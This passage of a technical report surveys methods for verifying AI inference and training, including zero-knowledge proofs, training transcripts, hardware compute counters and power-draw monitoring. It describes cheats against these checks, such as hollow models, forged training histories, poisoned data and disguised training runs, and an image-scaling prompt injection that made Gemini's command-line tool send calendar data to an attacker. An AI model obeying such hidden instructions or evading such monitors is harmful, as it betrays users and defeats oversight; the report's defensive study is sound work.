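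A prover can show that $a / b = c$ by supplying $c$ and proving that $a = b \cdot c$, with an allowance for rounding. For exponentials and square roots, most systems use a lookup table, and the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The average error was 0.026 per cent for GELU, another non-linear function, and the approximations changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

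A proof needs many lookups because every value requires its own, and rounding and range checks require more. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, or 26 million per token. Long inputs are especially slow to prove because attention, the part of the model that contains softmax, compares each token with all earlier ones. Solberg's system took 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove one sequence of the same total length.

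### Proving costs since 2024

In 2024, ZKML needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove inference for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, according to Song. A year later, zkGPT did the same for a 124-million-parameter version in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor, though Gong and colleagues put the time at about 25 seconds. By then, zkLLM had used a GPU to prove inference for a model with 13 billion parameters. In 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve proved inference for a model with 400 billion parameters.

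| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hardware | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s | About 200 KB | One A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 s | Not compared | 16-core CPU | Number of tokens not stated |
| NanoZK (2026) | One transformer block of width 128 | 94 s | Under 7 KB | One CPU | One block; GPT-2 has 12 of width 768 |
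| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | One H100 GPU | 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MiB | One RTX 6000D GPU | 153 sampled checks on one response |

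Solberg tried to compare some of these by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30 picoseconds per parameter per token, FlashProve 0.56 and Sable 0.48 to 0.75. The improvement since 2024 is probably real, although zkLLM ran on an older GPU, but the figures don't show which of the newer systems is faster. FlashProve hides the weights, as zkLLM does, while Sable doesn't. FlashProve's figure is also for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it counts only those. On a model of that kind, Sable takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds.

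By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely token after the input, while a Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices between tokens and the rule for stopping. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were complete.

NanoZK is the furthest from a working service. Wang proves each layer separately and links the proofs through hashes of the values that pass between layers, so many machines can work at once. But a block of width 256 needed more than the test machine's 64 GB of memory, and the proving time for GPT-2 (about 14 minutes on one GPU, or two minutes on twelve) is a projection. An auditor short on time could verify only the layers that most affect the output. At half the full effort, this covered about 10 percentage points more of the model's sensitivity than a random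 choice of layers. However, a provider that can predict the auditor's choice can cheat in the other layers.

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than generating it. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Sable's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as with a standard 8-bit service. At public GPU prices, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, and the insurer can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core. The expense would be negligible for a disputed claim, but few chat services could afford to multiply their computing bill by 90.

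Inference can be verified faster if customers accept weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which several parties compute on data that none of them can read, and a fingerprint in the results reveals cheating. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, this method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method.

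### The integer model and the served model

Proof systems work with whole numbers, but providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary with the server's load. Most systems therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, with fixed rules for every rounding step. The integer version differs slightly from the original model, so it sometimes produces different words.

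Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original on Wikipedia text. The two agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. If disagreements were independent between positions, an agreement rate of 86.3 per cent would mean that two models produce the same ten-token answer 23 per cent of the time.

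An integer model's answers may differ from those of the floating-point original without being worse. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But an honest provider that serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one will often be unable to prove the answer it gave. If the insurer received £450 from the floating-point model and the integer model returns £400, the provider cannot produce a valid proof for £450.

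The provider can avoid this by serving the integer model, as Solberg proposes. The proof then matches the served answer exactly, but customers no longer get the model whose test scores the developer published. The provider has to measure and report the difference. It also has to give up its usual serving software. Sable's software took 1.86 seconds for a job that the 8-bit service finished in about 1.1 seconds.

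Song points out that occasional failures to produce a proof also leak information. Whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate values, so someone who sends many requests and notes which ones fail learns something about those values. Even one failure in a million responses is too many for strict zero knowledge, because an attacker can send a million requests.

### FlashProve-Next

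Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, attempts to prove the floating-point computation itself. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran all the tests described here.

While the server answers a request, the system records the inputs and outputs of each operation. The provider commits to the recording, and the proof then checks a random sample of operations. For each one, it computes the exact result from the recorded inputs and tests whether rounding alone could explain any difference from the recorded output. Rounding to the common bf16 format can change a number by up to one part in 256. If the exact result is 400.9, this allows an error of about 1.6, so a recorded value of 400 passes and 410 fails. Rounding errors don't build up between checks, because each check starts from the server's recorded inputs.

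A valid proof supports a statement with three parts:

- The provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
- That computation produced the visible response to this request.
- The share of the computation outside the rounding tolerance, and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule, are both below public limits.

Both limits are 50 per cent by default, so a provider can skip just under half of the committed computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response. Lowering the limits to 10 per cent would raise the number of checks in the standard version from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

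Song defends the generous limits by arguing that realistic cheating affects far more than half of the computation. In tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, compressing the weights to 4 bits made every compressed operation fail. These operations made up 68 per cent of the computation, and the share rose to 100 per cent when Song also counted operations that depended on a failed one. Counting dependent operations made a larger difference in a test where the cheater skipped every other layer, saving 38 per cent of the computation, and recorded zeros in a way that kept the remaining operations consistent. The failed operations alone made up only 0.01 per cent of the computation, but including dependent operations raised the share to 99 per cent.

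Like other spot checks, this one is likely to miss a single false figure. If the provider changes one token in a 500-token report, so that £400 becomes £4,000, 51 random checks of the tokens miss the change about 90 per cent of the time. Song lists such small changes first among the system's exclusions. The others are:

- The model may cut its own reasoning short.
- External tools may return false information.
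- A provider may design a cheat around the proof system's own checks. Song estimates that one such method could avoid about 70 per cent of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4 per cent of the computation counts as bad.
- A provider may ignore parts of a long input that barely affect the result. With perfect knowledge of which parts to drop, this could save up to 55 per cent of the computation at 32,768 tokens, or 37 per cent if the server records one extra number for each step.

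Song considers cheats designed around the checks too exotic to be worth stopping. This is a weak reason to exclude them, because a dishonest provider has a direct incentive to study the checks it must pass.

Proving a response from the 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds in the fastest full-size test, or 570 including preparation, about 103 times as long as generating the response. Checking the proof took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. The test used 153 checks and a random seed that the client or an auditor releases only after receiving the provider's commitment. The version that needs no outside seed makes 315 checks and took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU. Song has not yet completed a proof that the faster version hides the provider's secrets. A test with a 4-billion-parameter model took 160 seconds but used only six checks, two from each of three pools. If exactly half of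 one pool were bad, the provider would escape detection a quarter of the time.

Honest servers passed the rounding test when they used the right settings. Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from five models. But PyTorch, which many developers use to run models, adds some long sums at lower precision by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 honestly computed results in one test fell outside the tolerance. Changing the setting reduced the server's throughput by 1 to 3 per cent, and recording the values for the proof reduced it by another 1 to 13 per cent.

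A 100-fold overhead is too high to prove every response, so Song suggests that the provider commit to all responses and prove a random 1 per cent of them.

### Valid proofs of hollow models

All of these proofs tie an answer to committed weights, but they don't show that the weights do anything useful. Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with what they call a hollow model. A provider declares a large architecture and fills most of it with weights that have no effect on the answer. It then commits to these weights and answers customers with the small model inside. The two models give the same answers, so the provider can prove that the large one produced them. The proof system works correctly, but the provider's claim about the model's real size is false.

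In the experiment, the small model had 6 layers of width 512, and the declared model had 12 layers of width 1,024. The hollow version took no longer to answer than the small model. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long to read the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. The proofs were each 88.3 KB and took almost the same time to produce. Gong and colleagues used a small model on a desktop processor, so the experiment doesn't show how customers would react to a commercial model that performed worse than its declared size suggested.

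The attack saves the provider money on answers but not on proofs, because the proof has to cover the whole declared architecture. If proving costs 50 times as much as answering and the provider proves every answer, the attack saves only about 1 per cent of the total. The attack is much more profitable when the provider proves only a sample of answers, as Song recommends, or charges more for a larger model.

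The attack applies to models with secret weights. If the weights are public, the customer can compute the commitment from the official files and compare it with the provider's. FlashProve-Next avoids the false claim about size by keeping the architecture secret and guaranteeing only that the provider used the model it committed to. But the customer doesn't learn how large that model is.

Gong and colleagues discuss several defences and consider none of them complete:

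- The provider could also prove that its weight matrices aren't mostly zeros. This adds a proof for every matrix, and an attacker could choose non-zero weights that still do nothing useful.
- Auditors could send difficult prompts, switch off parts of the network to see whether the answers get worse, or compare answers to rephrased questions. These tests make cheating riskier but can't rule it out.
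- The provider could run the model in a trusted execution environment, which brings back the need to trust the hardware. If the attested program carries out every declared operation, the provider no longer saves any computation, but the extra weights can still be useless.

An insurer mainly needs accurate estimates and has little reason to care how many parameters produce them. It could ask the provider to prove the committed model's score on a secret set of past claims, since padding a small model with unused weights wouldn't raise that score.

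## Verifying how a model was trained and how much compute it used

An insurer can confirm that the committed damage model produced an estimate without knowing how the developer trained that model. Suppose the insurer pays a contractor to fine-tune a general model (train it further) on photographs of past claims. The contractor could stop halfway, add photographs with the blue sticker that teaches the model to ignore damage, or hand back the general model almost unchanged. Governments have a related problem, because a treaty that limits large training runs works only if inspectors can tell how much computation a developer used.

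Training is harder to check than inference. A verifier can recompute an answer in seconds, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for months, and repeating it would cost as much as the original. The run also depends on random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and even a faithful repeat produces different weights because of rounding. Developers usually want to keep the data and the weights secret. There is also no official version of a newly trained model for a verifier to compare it with.

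### The training transcript

A training run is a long series of small updates. In step $t$, the training program $U$ takes the current state $W_t$ (the weights and the optimiser's running averages), a batch of examples $B_t$ and some random numbers $s_t$, and produces the next state:

$$W_{t+1} = U(W_t, B_t, s_t)$$

A training transcript records enough of this series for a verifier to check parts of it:

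1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the program and the starting weights.
2. A random seed fixes the order of the examples. The developer shouldn't be able to choose the seed, because order alone can do harm. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer a model by reordering clean data.
3. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint, a full copy of $W_t$, at regular intervals and publishes its hash.
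4. Afterwards, the verifier picks some segments, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, repeats the updates, and tests whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

If a run has 100 segments, repeating five of them takes 5 per cent of the original computation. If the developer falsified 20 segments, repeating five at random gives a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one falsified segment. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5 per cent.

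A transcript could also leave out other work that the same chips did. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips take snapshots of their own memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a version in which the hardware takes snapshots at random times and securely stores their hashes. In an audit, the developer has to produce the matching snapshots, together with code and data that explain how the memory changed from one snapshot to the next. Petrie and Aarne warn that such audits might take skilled engineers a lot of time and would expose sensitive details.

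### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The owner keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and the verifier reruns the training segments with the largest updates. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a plausible training history, which Jia and colleagues argued would take at least as much work as honest training.

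In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues found a forgery that takes much less computation by exploiting the verifier's tolerance for rounding. Suppose the stolen weights lie 100 units from a random starting point and the verifier accepts a difference of up to 1 unit. The thief draws a straight line from the start to the stolen weights and places a false checkpoint every 0.9 units. The thief also makes tiny changes to the training examples so that they produce almost no update. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights barely move, so they end up about 0.9 units from the next checkpoint and the segment passes.

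Choosing the largest updates to check created another weakness. A forger can add large, genuine updates to the training history for the verifier to check, and hide the false ones among the small updates. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, described attacks of this kind.

Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which asks whether a model learned from exactly the declared data. Its test for omitted data uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. Let $\ell(W, D)$ be the average error of weights $W$ on a set of examples $D$, let $D_i$ be the data declared for segment $i$, and let $V$ be similar data that the model never trained on. The verifier computes

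$$\Delta_i = \big[\ell(W_{i-1}, D_i) - \ell(W_i, D_i)\big] - \big[\ell(W_{i-1}, V) - \ell(W_i, V)\big]$$

If the error falls from 2.30 to 2.18 on the declared photographs and from 2.30 to 2.28 on unseen ones, then $\Delta_i$ is 0.10, which suggests that the model did train on $D_i$. For photographs that the contractor skipped, $\Delta_i$ would be near zero.

Added data is harder to find because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. It has to repeat segments and look for results that the declared data can't explain. In experiments with small language models, the researchers' tests caught all the forgeries then known from work on proof-of-learning. A handful of blue-sticker photographs would probably escape detection, because they change the weights very little and the verifier would have to repeat the right segment. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker,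 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed tests for code and data designed to fool partial repeats among the research still needed.

### AFTUNE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a transcript system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on their data but never see its weights. The provider trains the model on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE in a normal processor later repeats small parts of the training.

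A large model doesn't fit into such a TEE, so AFTUNE cuts the run into blocks in two directions. One block might cover layers 5 to 8 of the model during training steps 17 to 24. The provider stores the values that cross the block's edges and sends the customer their hashes. These values are:

- the activations that enter and leave the group of layers in each step,
- the gradients that pass back through the same edges,
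- the weights and the optimiser's state before the first step and after the last.

These values determine everything computed inside the block, so the TEE can rerun a block without the rest of the model. It first checks the stored values against their hashes, then checks that its own results match the stored values within a tolerance for rounding. Each block's output is a neighbouring block's input, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct. The customer chooses which blocks to check after the provider has sent all the hashes.

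Jin and colleagues measured these costs for 2,048 training examples:

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Stored evidence | Checking time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
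| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

By comparison, training a much smaller image model entirely inside a TEE took about 31 times as long as normal. Storage could be a bigger obstacle than time. If storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, the 8-billion-parameter model with blocks of four layers and eight steps would need about 71 terabytes for a million examples.

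The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. The researchers calculated the following figures for Llama-3.1-8B with the same block size:

| Cheating | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, only blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
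| Replace every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Change 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The 97.8 per cent chance of finding poisoned data appears to depend on checking most of the blocks that take in training data. The figures fit a grid of 128 blocks, of which only 16 take in training data, so a tenth of all the blocks is about 13 of those 16. If the insurer checked only two of the 16, its chance of finding the poison would be about 24 per cent.

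Checking all 128 blocks would take about 103 minutes of TEE time, for a run that took 63 seconds without AFTUNE. Several TEEs can share the work. Checking seven blocks is enough to detect most skipped training and takes under six minutes. The provider also needs some GPU time to rebuild the starting state of each block.

A tolerance can give an attacker room to cheat, as the forgeries of proof-of-learning showed. Jin and colleagues therefore measured how much an attacker would have to change the weights to plant a backdoor. The changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors from repeating the training in the 16-bit format bf16. In inference, however, bf16 rounding errors were often as large as the changes to the activations that would alter an answer, so the researchers recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic when checking inference.

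AFTUNE can show the insurer that the contractor followed the agreed recipe, provided nobody breaks the TEE. It starts from the hash of the provider's base model, so a backdoor already in that model will pass every check. It also covers only the run the provider declared. If the contractor used the same photographs to train a second model for a competitor, the transcript of the first run would still be valid.

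### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could replace the TEE. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step, including the weight update, and then combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Most such work focuses on fine-tuning methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the large base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a design whose proof fails if the provider swaps in a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the agreed settings. The design can also enforce quotas on the training data without revealing the examples.

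The best-known full proof of training is still very slow to generate. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step, on a batch of 16 images, for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the length of the training run.

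Faster proofs of inference suggest that proving short fine-tuning runs may become practical. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text. At FlashProve's speed, proving a run with a million tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model would take just under four hours on one GPU. This estimate is an extrapolation and leaves out the optimiser. Nobody appears to have proved the full training of a large language model from scratch.

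Some proofs that require less computation cover a property of the training or its result. One type shows that the developer limited the influence of each example and added the declared amount of noise, which protects the privacy of people in the data. Another type covers only the result. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves that the committed weights reach a claimed score on it. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* calls this a proof of training, but it gives little evidence of how the developer obtained the weights, because a developer who had stolen them could produce the same proof.

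### Hardware that counts operations

A government that limits training compute needs to know how many operations went into a model, including any the developer doesn't report. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building this accounting into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly documented processor that can read everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the keys that sign the chip's reports.

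Petrie and Aarne explain how many such chips could keep a joint count. Their method works like a chain of receipts:

1. Every chip restarts with an empty memory, a new identity and a count of zero.
2. When it sends data to another chip, it attaches its log, which lists every chip that could have influenced the data and how many operations each had performed.
3. The receiving chip merges this log into its own. For each chip listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
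4. When data leave the cluster, a signed certificate with the log goes with them.

The log has to list each chip separately because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose that chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. With separate entries, A's log lists "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which adds up to the correct 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 MB, much less than the gigabytes that such chips normally exchange.

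A developer could try to hide earlier operations from the count by stopping a run, exporting the half-trained weights and loading them into a new run as ordinary data. The system therefore records the hash and size of all data that enters from outside. The developer must either get an auditor to vouch for the data or show that it has existed for some time. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting to reach $10^{27}$.

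The count can be too high because it includes all work that could have influenced the result, whether or not it did. It can also be too low. If a chip generates a thousand practice solutions for a model to learn from and sends only the good ones, the log sent with them may miss later work on the failures. The local counts are also uncertain, because a chip would have to derive them from performance counters, the program code or its power use.

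Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described it as at an early design stage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built it into their chips, the new chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development.

### Network taps and power sensors

Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to existing data centres, which also avoids having to trust chips that a rival country may have designed. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, and two use devices outside them, namely network taps and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

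A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a detailed design that uses these taps. They hash all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks random hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. These computers, each trusted by a different party, repeat the declared work, compare results and send out only a short verdict.

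Training is harder to tap than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model by itself, so a tap on its outside link records the prompts and answers. In training, chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange gradients over much faster links. Cankaya suggests treating the whole cluster as one group or sampling the fast links. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

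Taps can reveal traffic that the declared work doesn't explain, but not a computation that sends nothing past them. An operator could train a secret model inside the monitored group while the group also answers customers' requests, and smuggle out the weights later. Cankaya therefore adds radio and sound sensors to catch data leaving by other routes. He also proposes to fill the machines' memory with random data from time to time and then ask for random pieces of it, which would show that no hidden model remained. This would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory.

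A power meter has different strengths. It shows that the chips are working even when they send nothing, but not which model they are running or on what data. In the plan of Baker and colleagues, inspectors would estimate the total amount of computing from the power readings and subtract the declared work, which they would verify by repeating samples of it:

$$C_{\text{unexplained}} = C_{\text{power}} - \sum_j C_{\text{declared},\,j}$$

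The remainder is only as accurate as the estimate. Suppose that 10,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, or about $10^{25}$ in total over 30 days. If the estimate is off by 5 per cent, the operator could hide $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations a month, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The operator could also exaggerate how inefficiently the declared work ran. If a job could use 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed and the operator claims it used only 30 per cent, a quarter of the declared time is free for other work. Baker and colleagues list better models of efficiency and power use among the unsolved problems.

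Using network taps and power meters together makes secret training harder to hide. Such training inside the tapped group would use power that the declared work doesn't account for. If the operator declares extra work to explain the power, the taps should have recorded matching traffic, and rerunning a random sample of that work can test whether it took place. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in a working data centre. Power meters are ordinary equipment, and stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but a tap that two hostile governments could both trust is still only a design.

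### Recognising training from its power draw

Three studies from 2026 tested whether power and similar signals can distinguish training from other work.

| Study | Signal | Test | Result without disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a GPU's power cable, 10 million readings a second | One H200 GPU, 930 recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the GPU's own readings, once a second | Nine GPU models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy |
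| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre, 20 readings a second | Simulation | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable and recorded its power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. It could identify training mainly by the brief drop in power when the optimiser updates the weights.

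*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from readings NVIDIA's GPUs already supply, such as power, temperature and memory use, so it needs no extra equipment. However, the operator's software passes on these readings and could falsify them. The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads as training. If 1 per cent of the GPUs an inspector tested were secretly being used for training, about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

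Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in repeated swings in a datacentre's power use. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange gradients, and the whole building's power use rises and falls as this cycle repeats about once a second. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The frequency of the swings varies, so Kimpson and colleagues tracked it with a method from sonar, for which two power readings a second are enough.

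All three studies also tested ways to disguise training. The most effective disguise against Gargiulo and Kulp's probe was to train a small LoRA add-on in short bursts between stretches of inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the drop in power raised this to at least 98 per cent, though Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected a similar mixture of LoRA training and inference only 43 per cent of the time.

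In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, an operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings by making the amount of work vary widely from step to step. But a day contains 288 such recordings, which gives the verifier many chances to detect the training. The verifier can't raise an alarm each time a recording is flagged, because a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. With a stricter threshold for the whole day, which gives an honest site a 0.1 per cent chance of an alarm, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result.

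These numbers are encouraging, but the data-centre result still needs a test at a real site. The researchers used their own model of inference, and they note that other work with a regular rhythm would set off the detector. It would also miss training in which the chips don't work in step. There appear to be no comparable experiments with network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that traffic should help distinguish training from inference because chips in training have to share gradients, while separate copies of a model answering customers don't. It adds that newer ways of distributing training may weaken this signal.

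The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that models now gain ability by computing for longer as they answer, and that training and inference may come to look more alike. Much of the time in reinforcement learning already goes to generating text, so its power readings could easily look like those from ordinary inference.

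### Undeclared computers

Every device described here has to be at the site or in the chip, so none of them can record training in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The tap and the power meter can back each other up only at a known site. Baker and colleagues treat detecting such training as a separate task, which includes finding large numbers of chips scattered over many small sites.

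Chips with the proposed enclosures could report their approximate location, and a register of chip sales could show how many are missing. Neither measure covers chips made or bought outside the system. The hashes of outside data could expose a model secretly trained on those chips if the developer brought it into a monitored cluster, but the developer could keep running it on the same chips instead.

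The remaining methods rely on human sources and intelligence gathering. A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and a large supply of electricity, any of which can reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Satellite images can support such evidence by showing new buildings and power lines, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. Nobody can calculate an error rate for these searches because the sites they miss are not counted.

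## Measuring the integrity of a whole pipeline

An insurer that pays for a cracked bumper relies on a camera, a file record, a model, a payment system and a log, and on the software that passes data between them. The payment can be wrong even when every check works as designed, because fraud can take place between two checks. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes the same problem in safety testing, where evidence from different stages of development is fragmented because there is no formal way to combine it.

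### From the sensor to the stored decision

Suppose that the claimant's phone signs on the sensor and that the insurer has good evidence at most of the later steps. The claim still passes through seven hand-offs:

| Hand-off | Claim | Evidence | Party trusted | Gap before the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene to sensor | The lens faced a damaged car | Depth data at best | The claimant | The scene may be staged or shown on a screen |
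| Sensor to file | This sensor recorded these pixels | The sensor's signature | The phone maker | An app may compress the file or strip its record |
| File to insurer | Someone cropped the picture and did nothing else | A C2PA manifest | The editing software's maker | The insurer's software decodes and resizes the picture |
| Insurer to model | The model received this picture | Usually none | Whoever wrote and runs the resizing code | The resized copy may show something else |
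| Model file to server | The server runs the model that the developer signed | A signature on the weights, and an attestation | The developer and the chip vendor | Someone may have compressed the weights after signing |
| Model to estimate | The model returned £400 | A proof, an attestation or a repeated run | Depends on the method | The price list or the repair manuals may be wrong |
| Estimate to decision | The insurer paid what the model returned | A log entry and the bank's signed confirmation | The log's witnesses and the bank | Nobody looks again unless there is a dispute |

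Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, state what would close the gaps between the digital steps. Each step must have run honestly, and its input must be the output of the step before:

$$H(\mathrm{output}_i) = H(\mathrm{input}_{i+1})$$

They knew of no pipeline that did this from the raw data to the answer. *Composable Attestation* (2026) proposes combining separate attestations of the hardware, the software environment, the model and its libraries. That would help with the listed parts, but an unlisted resizing program would remain unchecked.

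The stored record must also include these links. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for each answer that holds hashes of the query, the response and the model's weights, along with the time, the device, the compression level and the software version. A security chip in the device signs the certificate. The insurer's record should also contain hashes of the photograph the phone signed and of the resized copy, and the versions of the instructions and the price list. Without these, an investigator can't trace the estimate back to the camera.

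The documents a model retrieves are also part of the pipeline, but they are easy to overlook. An attacker who can't alter the data or forge a signature may still be able to influence which documents the system retrieves, such as which repair manual. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures how much each retrieved document affects an answer, and finds that the answer's citations can differ from the documents that influenced it.

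### A verified picture and an unverified resize

The insurer's server checks the signature on a photograph of a car, which measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. A program shrinks it to 1,000 by 750, and the provider proves that the model ran correctly on the small copy. If someone has tampered with the program so that it substitutes a picture of another car, both checks still pass, because neither one covers the resizing step.

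This gap is easy to close. Resizing is normally deterministic, so an auditor can repeat it with the same version of the software and compare hashes. If the auditor isn't allowed to see the photograph, a zero-knowledge proof can also show that the resizing was done correctly. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) lists three systems that produce such proofs, PhotoProof, ZK-IMG and VerITAS, and describes them as computationally demanding. Its own signatures need less computation, but they remain valid only after cropping, not after other edits.

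Even a correct resize can change what the model sees. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when software shrinks them. One such picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to the attacker, in a configuration that approved every tool call automatically. When the simplest resizing method shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each 4-by-4 square, so an attacker can control the whole small picture by changing about 6 per cent of the large one's pixels. More complex methods combine neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, and an attacker can calculate which ones to change.

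The reverse also works. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of pictures that have opposite correct answers and become identical, bit for bit, after the resize. Take a program that averages neighbouring pixels in pairs:

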